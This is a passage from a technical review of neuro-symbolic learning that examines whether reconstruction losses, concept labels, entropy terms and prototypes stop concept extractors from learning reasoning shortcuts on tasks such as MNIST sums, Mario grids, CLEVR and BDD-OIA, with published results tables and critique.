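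Generative accuracy compares only the sum of the two digits with the label, so it is less strict than its use of a separate classifier to read the digits suggests. Suppose VAEL has swapped the symbols for (1, 4) and (2, 3). When it samples the world (1, 4), the program gives the label 5, but the decoder has learned the same swap and draws a 2 and a 3. The classifier identifies both digits correctly, and the image counts as correct because they sum to 5.

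Merged symbols can also pass this test. A model could use the world (0, 5) for every image with the sum 5 and let the style code determine which of the six pairs to draw.

The score does rule out a decoder that ignores the symbols. VAEL draws the style code independently of the world when it generates a picture, so such a decoder would match the label only by chance, in 6.7 per cent of cases if all 100 digit pairs are equally common. VAEL reaches 79.2 per cent. The highest score to expect is about 94 per cent, because the classifier is right on only 97 per cent of single digits. So the symbols clearly control the sum of the digits in the picture, even if the meaning of each symbol is still uncertain.

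Generation under a new program is a better test. After training VAEL on sums, Misino and colleagues replaced the addition rule with multiplication, subtraction or powers and left the network weights unchanged. ProbLog can sample worlds that satisfy a condition, so requesting a product of 6 gives only pairs such as (2, 3), which the decoder then draws. A model that had swapped (1, 4) and (2, 3) would draw a 1 and a 4, whose product is 4. The published images match the requested results, but the paper reports no accuracy score for these tasks.

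The models for these tasks also had digit labels. In an appendix, Misino and colleagues note that VAEL may exchange (3, 2) and (2, 3), which would give wrong results for subtraction and powers. They therefore label the digits in 100 training images, one for each pair of digits, and describe this as "an agreement between the model and the human".

One hundred images are only 0.24 per cent of the training set, but they cover every concept vector. By the earlier counting formulas, labels for all 100 pairs rule out every map except the correct one, with or without a decoder. The labels are therefore enough to explain why multiplication works, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether reconstruction helped to ground the digits. It suggests that the network generalises well from one labelled image per pair.

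The Mario experiment is better evidence, because the appendix mentions extra labels only for MNIST. Suppose the same map α assigns grid positions to the states before and after a step. Then α must map every step to a step in the same direction, so it can only shift the whole grid by a fixed amount. Any nonzero shift would move some of the nine cells off the grid, so the labels and rules determine the positions without reconstruction.

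If the encoder could treat each pair of states separately, far more maps would fit. Each of the four directions has six pairs, so there would be (6!)⁴, or about 2.7 × 10¹¹, one-to-one maps. VAEL's decoder seems to draw one state at a time, since its input has room for only nine position values. This should favour a shared map.

After training, Misino and colleagues replaced the Mario program with rules for shortest paths that go up first or right first. The generated sequences follow these paths, which would be unlikely if the learned positions were permuted. The evidence is again sample images without a score.

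### AbdGen: finding symbol values that fit the rules

*Generating by Understanding* (Peng, Zha and colleagues, 2023) introduces AbdGen, short for abductive visual generation, which selects one world that fits the label, whereas VAEL averages over all of them. Abduction means reasoning from an observation to an explanation. Here, the observation is a set of images known to obey certain rules, and the explanation is a set of symbol values that would satisfy those rules. AbdGen combines this search with an autoencoder that has separate encoders for symbols and style.

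The symbol encoder outputs a vector z_sym. A codebook holds one learned vector z_Y for each possible value Y of a symbol, and the probability of a value depends on how close its vector is:

P(Y) = exp(−‖z_sym − z_Y‖) / Σ_Y′ exp(−‖z_sym − z_Y′‖)

With two values at distances 0.5 and 2.5, the nearer one has probability 0.88. The decoder receives the codebook vector of the most likely value instead of z_sym. For nine grid positions, it therefore receives only nine different symbol vectors, so the encoder can't pass extra information to it through small differences between probabilities.

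A training case is a short sequence of images, such as Mario walking right as far as possible and then up. The network predicts a position for each image, and a Prolog program checks the predicted sequence against the rules. If the sequence breaks a rule, AbdGen samples a fixed-size pool of alternatives and takes the first one that passes, or skips the case if none does. It then trains the symbol encoder using the accepted positions as labels, alongside the usual reconstruction loss. No gradient passes through the logic, so any reasoning system can check the sequences.

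Five images with nine possible positions each allow 9⁵ = 59,049 combinations, so the order of the search matters. AbdGen ranks the candidates with an attention network that first learns from cases with true labels, which make up 10 per cent of the data in the main experiments. If several explanations pass the check, these labels influence which one AbdGen tries first, and the accepted explanation becomes a training target even if it is wrong.

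The amount of ambiguity depends on the rules. Five images of Mario contain four steps, which on a 3 × 3 grid can only be two steps right and two steps up from the bottom left corner. Only one explanation fits, so the rules determine the labels of all five images.

The experiment on dSprites, a data set of simple white shapes, is different. Each case is a pair of images. The rules require the shape class k to equal the scale class and the orientation class to be k or k + 1. Scale and orientation both have to be one class higher in the second image than in the first. With each image written as (shape, orientation), the allowed pairs form two chains:

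(0, 0) → (1, 1) → (2, 2)

(0, 1) → (1, 2) → (2, 3)

Each training pair is one arrow. A concept map satisfies the rules if it sends each chain to itself or to the other chain, so by hand calculation there are four such maps when all four arrows occur in training. Two of them send both chains to the same one, and perfect reconstruction rules these out. Of the other two, one is correct and one swaps the chains, which gets every orientation wrong but every shape and scale right. One labelled image is enough to tell them apart. Without reconstruction, it would take two labelled images, one from each chain.

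Peng and colleagues measured how often the predicted symbols match the true ones:

| Share of data with labels | dSprites | Mario |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84.7% | 86.9% |
| 10% | 89.3% | 94.0% |
| 50% | 94.2% | 99.5% |
| 100% | 97.0% | 100.0% |

Unlike VAEL's scores, these directly test whether the symbols have their intended meaning. With 10 per cent of the labels, AbdGen scored almost as well as three other autoencoders trained with all the labels. But those baselines didn't use the rules, and Peng and colleagues didn't train AbdGen without the reconstruction loss, so the loss's contribution is again unknown.

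They also compared AbdGen with VAEL on moves that neither model had seen in training. AbdGen with 10 per cent of the labels reached similar results to VAEL with all of them. But VAEL's labels were directions of movement, while AbdGen's were positions, which are the concepts themselves, so the comparison does not show that AbdGen needs less information about its concepts.

### Keeping the symbols out of the style code

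AbdGen explicitly trains its style encoder to keep symbol information out of the style code, which VAEL leaves to the KL term. An extra classifier learns to predict the symbol values from the style code, and its gradient is reversed before it reaches the style encoder, so the encoder learns to remove the information the classifier uses. For a second loss, AbdGen replaces symbol values at random and uses a set of discriminators to judge whether the resulting image looks like a real image with those values. This loss discourages changes in one symbol from affecting the others.

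Peng and colleagues tested these losses on UTKFace, a set of face photographs, with age and gender as symbols. They changed the symbols and measured how far the generated image moved from the input. The distance was 2,901 with both losses, 508 without the classifier and 515 without the discriminators. Without the classifier, the decoder presumably took age and gender from the style code, so changing the symbols had much less effect. This is more direct evidence of the problem than the experiments on reasoning shortcuts provide. However, distance measures only how much the image changes, not whether the change is correct.

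The classifier is unlikely to repair bad symbols by itself, because its targets are the values that abduction has chosen. If AbdGen gave 2s and 3s the same symbol, the classifier wouldn't be trained to separate them. The style code could still encode the difference, as long as it didn't reveal which images have the merged symbol. For example, the coordinate that distinguishes 2s from 3s could encode slant in all the other digits. The loss protects symbols that are already good, so something else has to produce them.

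### When the model also has to learn the rules

AbdGen can also learn a missing rule. It searches for symbol values and a rule H that together explain all the positive cases and none of the negative ones. Among these rules, it favours short ones by giving each a probability proportional to 1/length(H)², where length is the number of clauses. Negative cases are necessary because a weak rule, such as "move right or up in any order", also explains every walk that goes right first. On Mario, 83 per cent of the learned rules were correct, compared with none for an earlier method that used only positive cases.

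Learning the rule makes the symbols more ambiguous, because a wrong rule can compensate for wrong symbols. If the model maps every position to its mirror image, the rule "right first, then up" becomes "left first, then up", which is just as short. In the Mario experiment, the program receives the final position of every walk, which, together with the labelled images, rules out the mirrored mapping.

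The search also becomes much slower. AbdGen builds rules from templates called meta-rules, and more templates mean more combinations to search. *Pre-Training Meta-Rule Selection Policy for Visual Generative Abductive Learning* (2025) uses symbol sequences without images to train a network to choose a few templates from a pool of six. The reward is 0 if no rule can be found with the chosen templates and 2^(6 − n) otherwise, where n is the number chosen, so a successful choice of two templates gets twice the reward of a successful choice of three.

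| Templates | Mario, right first | MNIST, running product |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand | 95.9% | 95.2% |
| Chosen by the network | 87.4% | 81.2% |
| Two at random | 16.1% | 17.3% |
| All six | 0% | 0% |

The scores are the share of searches that found a rule. With all six templates, every search ran past the limit of 30 seconds.

According to the appendix, training begins with only 20 to 30 labelled images for Mario and 20 for MNIST, an average of two per digit. This gives symbol accuracies of only about 50 and 60 per cent, but the paper reports that an initial error below 50 per cent is usually enough. The rules can then correct many of the remaining mistakes. The labels probably serve mainly to choose between permutations, which takes far less data than learning to recognise digits.

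### What a few concept labels add to reconstruction

Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning*, train the perception part without any rules. Their model is a variational autoencoder with slot attention. The code of each slot has separate parts for position, presence, shape, colour, size and material. The loss is

L = L_recon + β · L_KL + δ · L_sup + λ · L_coord + γ · L_presence

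where L_recon is the squared pixel error and the last three terms compare the predicted properties, coordinates and presence with labels. These three apply only to the labelled images, which can be as few as 1 per cent of the data. Because slots have no fixed order, the Hungarian algorithm first finds the best match between slots and labelled objects. Only after this training does a separate program, such as the rule learner Popper, use the predicted symbols.

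Reconstruction alone can't produce these symbols. It doesn't determine which part of the code holds colour and which holds shape, since a decoder can learn either arrangement. It also gives no reason to divide a continuous range of codes into red, green and blue. The concept labels determine where each property goes, the boundaries between categories, and what each category is called. With labels for every value, the names can't be permuted, and the remaining errors are ordinary recognition errors.

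On CLEVR, a set of 70,000 computer-generated scenes with simple objects, 1 per cent means 700 labelled images. Accuracy depends strongly on the concept:

| Images with labels | Shape | Colour | Size | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71.4% | 21.8% | 88.1% | 83.6% |
| 5% | 80.8% | 44.5% | 96.1% | 90.4% |
| 15% | 84.1% | 78.7% | 97.4% | 94.1% |
| 100% | 93.1% | 91.4% | 98.8% | 96.8% |

Accuracy is lowest for colour, even though encoding colour helps reduce the pixel error. With 700 labelled images and a decoder trained on all 70,000, the model classifies colour correctly only 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with about 12.5 per cent for guessing among CLEVR's eight colours. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to the large visual variation within each colour. Alternatively, the code may contain enough information about colour to redraw the objects, but in a form that the classifier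 can't learn to read from so few labels.

Success at a later reasoning task can hide such errors. Popper learned the rule "contains a yellow sphere" from the symbols produced by the model trained with 1 per cent of the labels, even though most of its colours were wrong. Tiwari and colleagues think the shape predictions were informative enough. Popper needed more than 25 per cent of the labels to learn a rule that combined a large blue sphere with a small yellow one, and could learn "blue sphere in front of yellow cube" only with 75 per cent.

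The experiments don't separate the effect of reconstruction from that of the labels. Separating them on CLEVR would require a second model with the same slots and the same 700 labelled images but no decoder. Tiwari and colleagues compared their model with three baselines on photographs of skin lesions, using labels for 1 per cent of the images. Their model had the lowest diagnostic accuracy on the data set used for training, at 65.7 per cent against 77.9 to 81.5 per cent for the baselines. It had the highest accuracy on a second data set that none of the models had trained on, at 74.7 per cent against 69.5 per cent for the best baseline, the pretrained vision model DINOv2. Neither result can be attributed to the decoder, because the models differ in architecture and pretraining as well as in whether they reconstruct the image.

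## Measured effects on concepts and on label accuracy

The experiments with generative models do not show how much the decoder contributes, because none of them trained the same model without it. Marconato and colleagues made that comparison in their longer 2023 paper, using three neuro-symbolic systems on MNIST-EvenOdd. Two years later, Andolfi and Giunchiglia repeated it with new runs. In both studies, reconstruction alone failed to give the digits their correct meaning. The findings differ more on how reconstruction affects label accuracy and how much it adds to other remedies.

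### The 2023 experiment

The data set has 6,720 training, 1,920 validation and 960 test pairs, drawn from 16 of the 100 ordered digit pairs. All three systems used per-object extractors, and every score is an average over ten runs. Concept F1 measures how well the predicted digits match the true ones, as label F1 does for the sums.

The experiment includes Logic Tensor Networks (LTN) as well as DeepProbLog and Semantic Loss. LTN translates the rules into fuzzy logic, in which a rule can be partly satisfied, and trains the extractor to increase how well the rules are satisfied. At test time, it takes the most likely digits and chooses the label that best satisfies the rules given those digits. DeepProbLog also derives the label from the rules, whereas Semantic Loss uses a separate network to predict it.

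| System | Label F1, labels only | Label F1, with reconstruction | Concept F1, labels only | Concept F1, with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 85.1 ± 4.6 | 79.8 ± 1.0 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 0.1 ± 0.0 |
| Semantic Loss | 99.3 ± 0.2 | 99.5 ± 0.2 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 0.1 ± 0.0 |
| LTN | 98.1 ± 0.2 | 76.3 ± 1.1 | 0.3 ± 0.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

A concept F1 of 0.1 is much worse than guessing, since naming the digits at random would score about 10. An extractor scores close to zero only if it consistently misnames nearly every digit, which is the pattern a reasoning shortcut produces.

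However, concept F1 can't distinguish merged digits from permuted ones. If every digit has its own symbol, the only remaining shortcut is to exchange even and odd digits, which also gets every digit wrong and would have an F1 of zero. So these scores alone don't show that reconstruction failed to separate the digits. The 2025 rerun does show this, at least for its own runs, because all three systems with reconstruction had a collapse score of 0.70, while the exchange uses all ten symbols and would have a collapse score of 0.

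This doesn't contradict Proposition 6, which covers only extractors at the exact minimum of the penalty and assumes that the style code contains no information about digit identity. DeepProbLog and LTN with reconstruction clearly didn't reach the minimum of the label loss, since they got many sums of the kind used in training wrong. It is harder to tell whether they reached the minimum of the penalty, because neither paper reports a reconstruction error.

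The low-scoring models aren't reasoning shortcuts under the strict definition, which requires a shortcut to be optimal on the training labels. Marconato and colleagues call them sub-optimal shortcuts. The theory of which maps remain possible at the optimum therefore explains little about these runs, which stopped before reaching it.

### The 2025 rerun

Andolfi and Giunchiglia took implementations of the three systems from a public benchmark suite and trained each configuration for ten epochs with each of ten random seeds. They list weights for an entropy term but none for reconstruction, so it's unclear how strong the reconstruction penalty was or whether anyone tuned it. The scores below are theirs multiplied by 100.

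| System | Label accuracy, labels only | Label accuracy, with reconstruction | Label F1, labels only | Label F1, with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 87 | 75 | 94 | 74 |
| Semantic Loss | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| LTN | 61 | 72 | 66 | 71 |

In 2025, reconstruction again lowered label accuracy for DeepProbLog but not for Semantic Loss. LTN gained 5 points of label F1, after losing 22 in 2023. Most of this difference comes from the runs without reconstruction, where LTN scored 98.1 in 2023 and only 66 in 2025. With reconstruction, LTN scored 76.3 in 2023 and 71 in 2025, while DeepProbLog scored 79.8 and 74. These scores are fairly similar in the two papers, and how much reconstruction seems to reduce label accuracy depends heavily on how well the baseline happened to train.

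The paper describes its test pairs as absent from training, but the label scores can't come from such pairs. With an entropy term, for example, DeepProbLog got 99 per cent of the sums and 1 per cent of the digits right while using three symbols, and no three symbols can produce the sums of the 84 unseen pairs. The label scores must come from combinations seen in training, where a shortcut can still give the right sums, so they understate the harm done by bad concepts.

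### Why label accuracy fell

Marconato and colleagues attribute the lower label scores to the remedies, which they say tend to interfere with label supervision in DeepProbLog and LTN. They report this interference for all the runs of these two systems with reconstruction. They think Semantic Loss avoids this because a separate network predicts its labels.

That explanation for Semantic Loss seems right, but it makes the score of 99.5 less reassuring. The label network reads the scores for both digits and can output 12 whether or not the most likely digits add up to 12. Marconato and colleagues note that in one run without any remedy, the digits didn't always form a correct combination, even though the label predictions were good. Nobody reports what labels the rules would derive from the digits this system predicts. Reconstruction may have disturbed its digits as much as it did in the other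 systems without affecting label F1.

The paper doesn't analyse the interference. The correct digits satisfy both goals, but the two gradients may still compete, which is one possible cause. Early in training, the reconstruction loss may push the symbols towards encoding stroke thickness, while the label loss pushes them towards values that add up to the correct label. Both losses update the same weights, so training may get stuck in a compromise. Measuring the angle between the two gradients during training would test this.

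Leakage could also contribute, depending on where it happens. If digit identity leaks into the style code, the extractor can still fit the labels, so this would explain low digit accuracy but not low sum accuracy. If the decoder receives soft probabilities, the reconstruction loss can push them to encode details of the handwriting. A strong enough push could change which digit is most likely, which would lower sum accuracy too.

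Some of the label errors occur even without a reconstruction loss. Trained on labels alone, DeepProbLog reached only 85.1 on MNIST-EvenOdd, although a perfect solution exists. On a smaller task with the sums 0+1, 0+2 and 1+3, also without reconstruction, label F1 was 68.1 for DeepProbLog and 67.4 for LTN. These systems easily get stuck in poor solutions, and adding another loss may make this more likely.

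The rerun provides weak evidence of this. DeepProbLog with reconstruction had a label accuracy of 75 per cent, with a spread over ten seeds that rounds to zero. If the 16 pairs are equally common, a model that gets exactly four of them wrong has this accuracy. DeepProbLog had the same accuracy, with equally little spread, when the extra loss came from concept labels and there was no decoder. So this system may often get stuck at 75 per cent, whatever the cause.

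Misreading very few digits is enough to produce this result. One of the three-symbol shortcuts described earlier reads both 2 and 7 as "5". If a model read them as "7" instead, it would get 12 for both 2+8 and 3+7, and all the other training sums would remain correct. The readings of 0, 2, 5 and 7 are easy to change in this way because each digit occurs with only one partner.

The averages fell even though Marconato and colleagues selected the reconstruction weights by label F1, so tuning doesn't explain away the drop. But the smallest reconstruction weight they tried was 0.1, while they tried weights as low as 0.01 for concept labels, which also interfered with LTN's training. A reconstruction weight of 0.01 might have preserved label accuracy too, though it would have constrained the digits less.

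### Adding reconstruction to other remedies

Both papers also combined reconstruction with entropy regularisation and with concept labels for every 4 and every 9 in the training images. Each of these digits appears in 4 of the 16 pairs, so if the pairs are equally common, 3,360 digits need labels, a quarter of the total.

Entropy regularisation discourages the extractor from ignoring some of the symbols. It measures how often the extractor uses each value of a concept over the data, and adds the penalty

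1 − (1/k) Σ_i H(p(c_i))

where k is the number of concepts, p(c_i) is the average distribution of concept i, and H is its entropy, scaled so that a uniform distribution scores 1. The penalty is zero if the extractor uses all ten digits equally often. The correct digits aren't quite uniform in MNIST-EvenOdd, but by hand calculation they have a penalty of only 0.02, against 0.53 for a shortcut with the symbols "3", "5" and "7". Like reconstruction, this term works against merging, but it needs no decoder and no separation of style from content.

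The next table shows concept F1 before and after adding reconstruction to each of these remedies.

| Reconstruction added to | DeepProbLog, 2023 | DeepProbLog, 2025 | Semantic Loss, 2023 | Semantic Loss, 2025 | LTN, 2023 | LTN, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.1 → 0.1 | 4 → 7 | 0.2 → 0.1 | 4 → 1 | 0.3 → 0.0 | 5 → 5 |
| Entropy | 0.1 → 0.2 | 1 → 9 | 0.1 → 0.1 | 1 → 1 | 53.9 → 38.1 | 55 → 61 |
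| Concept labels | 0.1 → 1.9 | 1 → 1 | 21.5 → 61.5 | 22 → 46 | 0.2 → 0.2 | 12 → 10 |
| Entropy and concept labels | 88.0 → 96.2 | 96 → 98 | 41.5 → 47.2 | 31 → 35 | 98.6 → 98.5 | 98 → 95 |

The clearest gain is for Semantic Loss with concept labels. In 2023, with labels for only 4 and 9, the system learned little beyond those two digits, so it scored about 20. With reconstruction, the best run by label F1 got six of the ten digits right. This fits the earlier prediction that reconstruction makes each concept label more useful. The 2025 gain is smaller, and the collapse score fell from 0.60 to 0.47.

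If an extractor processes each object separately and satisfies all the training sums, labels for 4 and 9 should have been enough to determine the other eight digits without reconstruction. With Semantic Loss, the label network can predict the right sum even from digits that don't add up to it, which is presumably why the model didn't learn the other eight from those labels.

DeepProbLog gained almost nothing from the same combination. It averaged 1.9 over ten runs, with a spread of 4.4, so perhaps one or two runs learned a few digits and the rest learned none. In the run that Marconato and colleagues show for concept labels alone, the model misread even the 4s and 9s, for which it had labels. Reconstruction had no correctly named digits to build on, and in the run shown for the combination, the model still used only three symbols.

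LTN scored 0.2 for a different reason. The concept labels had the weight of 0.01 mentioned above, both with and without reconstruction, so they barely affected its digit predictions. This result is therefore weak evidence about whether reconstruction can help once LTN can recognize a few digits.

With entropy and concept labels, reconstruction raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 88.0 to 96.2 and its label F1 from 91.9 to 95.4. The improvement was mostly in reliability. Without reconstruction, some runs recovered every digit, but the one shown got the 7s wrong. Adding reconstruction reduced the spread of scores from 6.3 to 0.2. The rerun shows the same pattern, though the gain is smaller. Its average rose from 96 to 98, and its spread fell from 6 to almost nothing. If only a few runs fail, a further term that helps keep the digits distinct may be enough to correct them.

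Reconstruction did not improve LTN's score, which entropy and concept labels had already raised to 98.6. Adding reconstruction left the score at 98.5 in 2023 and lowered it from 98 to 95 in 2025.

Reconstruction sometimes lowered concept or label F1. In the 2023 results, adding it to LTN with entropy lowered concept F1 from 53.9 to 38.1, while label F1 rose from 81.9 to 97.9. The run shown had learned the odd digits correctly but had learned a shortcut for the even ones, which gives correct sums with half the digits wrong. For DeepProbLog with entropy, adding reconstruction cut label F1 from 98.1 to 75.4, the largest drop in the paper, and left the digits as wrong as before. In the rerun, label F1 fell less, from 99 to 85.

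Adding more remedies doesn't always help either. Semantic Loss did best with reconstruction and concept labels. Adding entropy to these two lowered its concept F1 from 61.5 to 47.2 in 2023 and from 46 to 35 in 2025. Tuning the remedies' weights together might improve some of these combinations.

In theory, reconstruction prevents merging, so the collapse score is the most direct test of it. Across the twelve pairs of results from the 2025 paper in the table, adding reconstruction lowered the score in five, left it unchanged in three and raised it in four. The largest fall was for Semantic Loss with concept labels. The largest rise, from 0.08 to 0.21, was for LTN with entropy, even though its concept F1 went up slightly. These results are weak support for the mechanism, at least with this decoder and these training settings.

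### Prototypes as an alternative

Andolfi and Giunchiglia ran these comparisons to test their own remedy, which starts from one labelled image per digit. A network turns each image into a vector, and the vector of a labelled image is the prototype for its digit. If a digit has several labelled images, its prototype is the average of their vectors. The distances from a new image's vector to the prototypes determine the digit probabilities, as with AbdGen's codebook, except that the formula squares the distances.

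Training alternates between classifying the labelled images correctly and satisfying the rules on the unlabelled ones. The label loss can still move an image towards the wrong prototype, but the gradient is small for distant prototypes. An ordinary classifier has no such link between an image's appearance and the symbols the rules can push it towards.

| Method, MNIST-EvenOdd | Labelled digits | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | LTN |
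|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | none | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Reconstruction, entropy and concept labels | every 4 and 9 | 98 | 35 | 95 |
| Pretraining on labelled images | one per digit | 55 | 42 | 39 |
| Pretraining, then further training on the same images | one per digit | 81 | 71 | 64 |
| Prototypes | one per digit | 96 | 98 | 95 |

The scores are concept F1. Prototypes use ten labelled images instead of thousands, yet they match the full combination of remedies for two systems and far exceed it for Semantic Loss. They have an advantage over reconstruction alone, because their ten labels cover all ten digits, so none can be swapped. The two rows with pretraining are fairer comparisons, because there an ordinary extractor is trained on the same ten images, plus rotated, shifted and distorted copies. It still does worse than prototypes.

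The comparison doesn't include a model trained with both these ten labelled images and a decoder. In theory, the two should complement each other, because the labels would supply the names and reconstruction would keep the digits apart. The experiment tests reconstruction only with labels for 4 and 9 or with no concept labels, so it can't show whether adding reconstruction would close the gap between pretraining and prototypes.

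Prototypes do not have a stronger guarantee against merging either. Andolfi and Giunchiglia count the shortcuts that remain if all images of a digit lie closest to the same prototype and no two digits share a prototype. This assumes the separation that a reconstruction penalty is supposed to produce, so the experiments are better evidence for prototypes than the count is.

The prototype method also depends on having labels for every concept. Kand-Logic is a task about the shapes and colours of simple figures, labelled by whether they follow a given pattern. On this task, DeepProbLog with prototypes had a concept F1 of 94 when every concept had a labelled example, 65 when one had none and 42 when two had none. Without prototypes, it scored 25. A reconstruction penalty doesn't need labelled examples of each concept, which could matter if some concepts are rare, but the paper has no reconstruction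 runs on this task.

*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) combines prototypes with a search over symbol values. Before training, a solver or generator lists digit combinations that obey the rules. For each training pair, the method keeps several combinations with the right sum, scores them by how close the images are to the corresponding prototypes, and trains the extractor towards the highest-scoring ones. During training, a random walk proposes replacements so that the method can correct a bad first choice. No gradient passes through the rules, and each task needs only a new list and a way to move between combinations.

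With one labelled image per digit, this method reached 96 per cent digit accuracy on MNIST-EvenOdd, averaged over ten seeds. An earlier method that searches the valid combinations using only the network's own predictions reached 27 per cent. On small Sudoku boards made of handwritten digits, the two methods reached 99 and 32 per cent respectively. Galván-López and colleagues conclude that the search needs information about what the symbols look like, which the network doesn't have at the start.

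A decoder could provide some of that information without labels if each valid combination were scored by how well the decoder reconstructs the images from it. But none of the baselines in these experiments reconstructs the input, so the results don't show how much of the gain requires labelled images. The baselines are the earlier search method, a version of it that keeps several candidates, and prototypes with Semantic Loss.

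### Driving scenes and joint extractors

Neither of the two papers that tested reconstruction on digits reports its effect on real images. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA with entropy regularisation, concept labels, or both, but not with a decoder.

| DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, 2023 | Label F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Entropy | 72.1 | 48.1 |
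| Concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Entropy and concept labels | 68.3 | 61.7 |

A reconstruction variant would first have to be compared with the entropy term, which also needs no concept labels. The entropy term raised concept F1 by almost nine points without lowering label F1. Training with concept labels raised concept F1 more but lowered label F1 by about three points, so label accuracy can also fall without a decoder and on tasks other than digits. Even an extractor trained directly on the concept labels and then frozen reached a concept F1 of only 60.3, partly because some of the annotations are poor, which leaves about 20 points for any unsupervised method to gain.

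Andolfi and Giunchiglia tested prototypes on the same data with 126 annotated frames, and concept F1 rose from 8 to 16. The gains in the two papers can't be compared directly because their baselines, 39.4 and 8, are too far apart. Andolfi and Giunchiglia claim in their introduction that reconstruction fails in harder settings such as those in the benchmark suite. The experiments support this for MNIST-EvenOdd, which belongs to the suite, but provide no evidence for it on Kand-Logic or BDD-OIA.

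The digit experiments also don't test reconstruction with an extractor that reads both digits together, where in theory it should remove the most maps. Marconato and colleagues trained joint extractors on MNIST-Addition with all 100 pairs, as they did for parity. Of 30 near-optimal runs for each system, 96.7 per cent learned a shortcut with DeepProbLog, 82.9 per cent with Semantic Loss and all of them with LTN. Per-object extractors reduced all three figures to zero. The paper didn't test a decoder, so these experiments measure the effect of reconstruction on a joint extractor only in the toy parity task.
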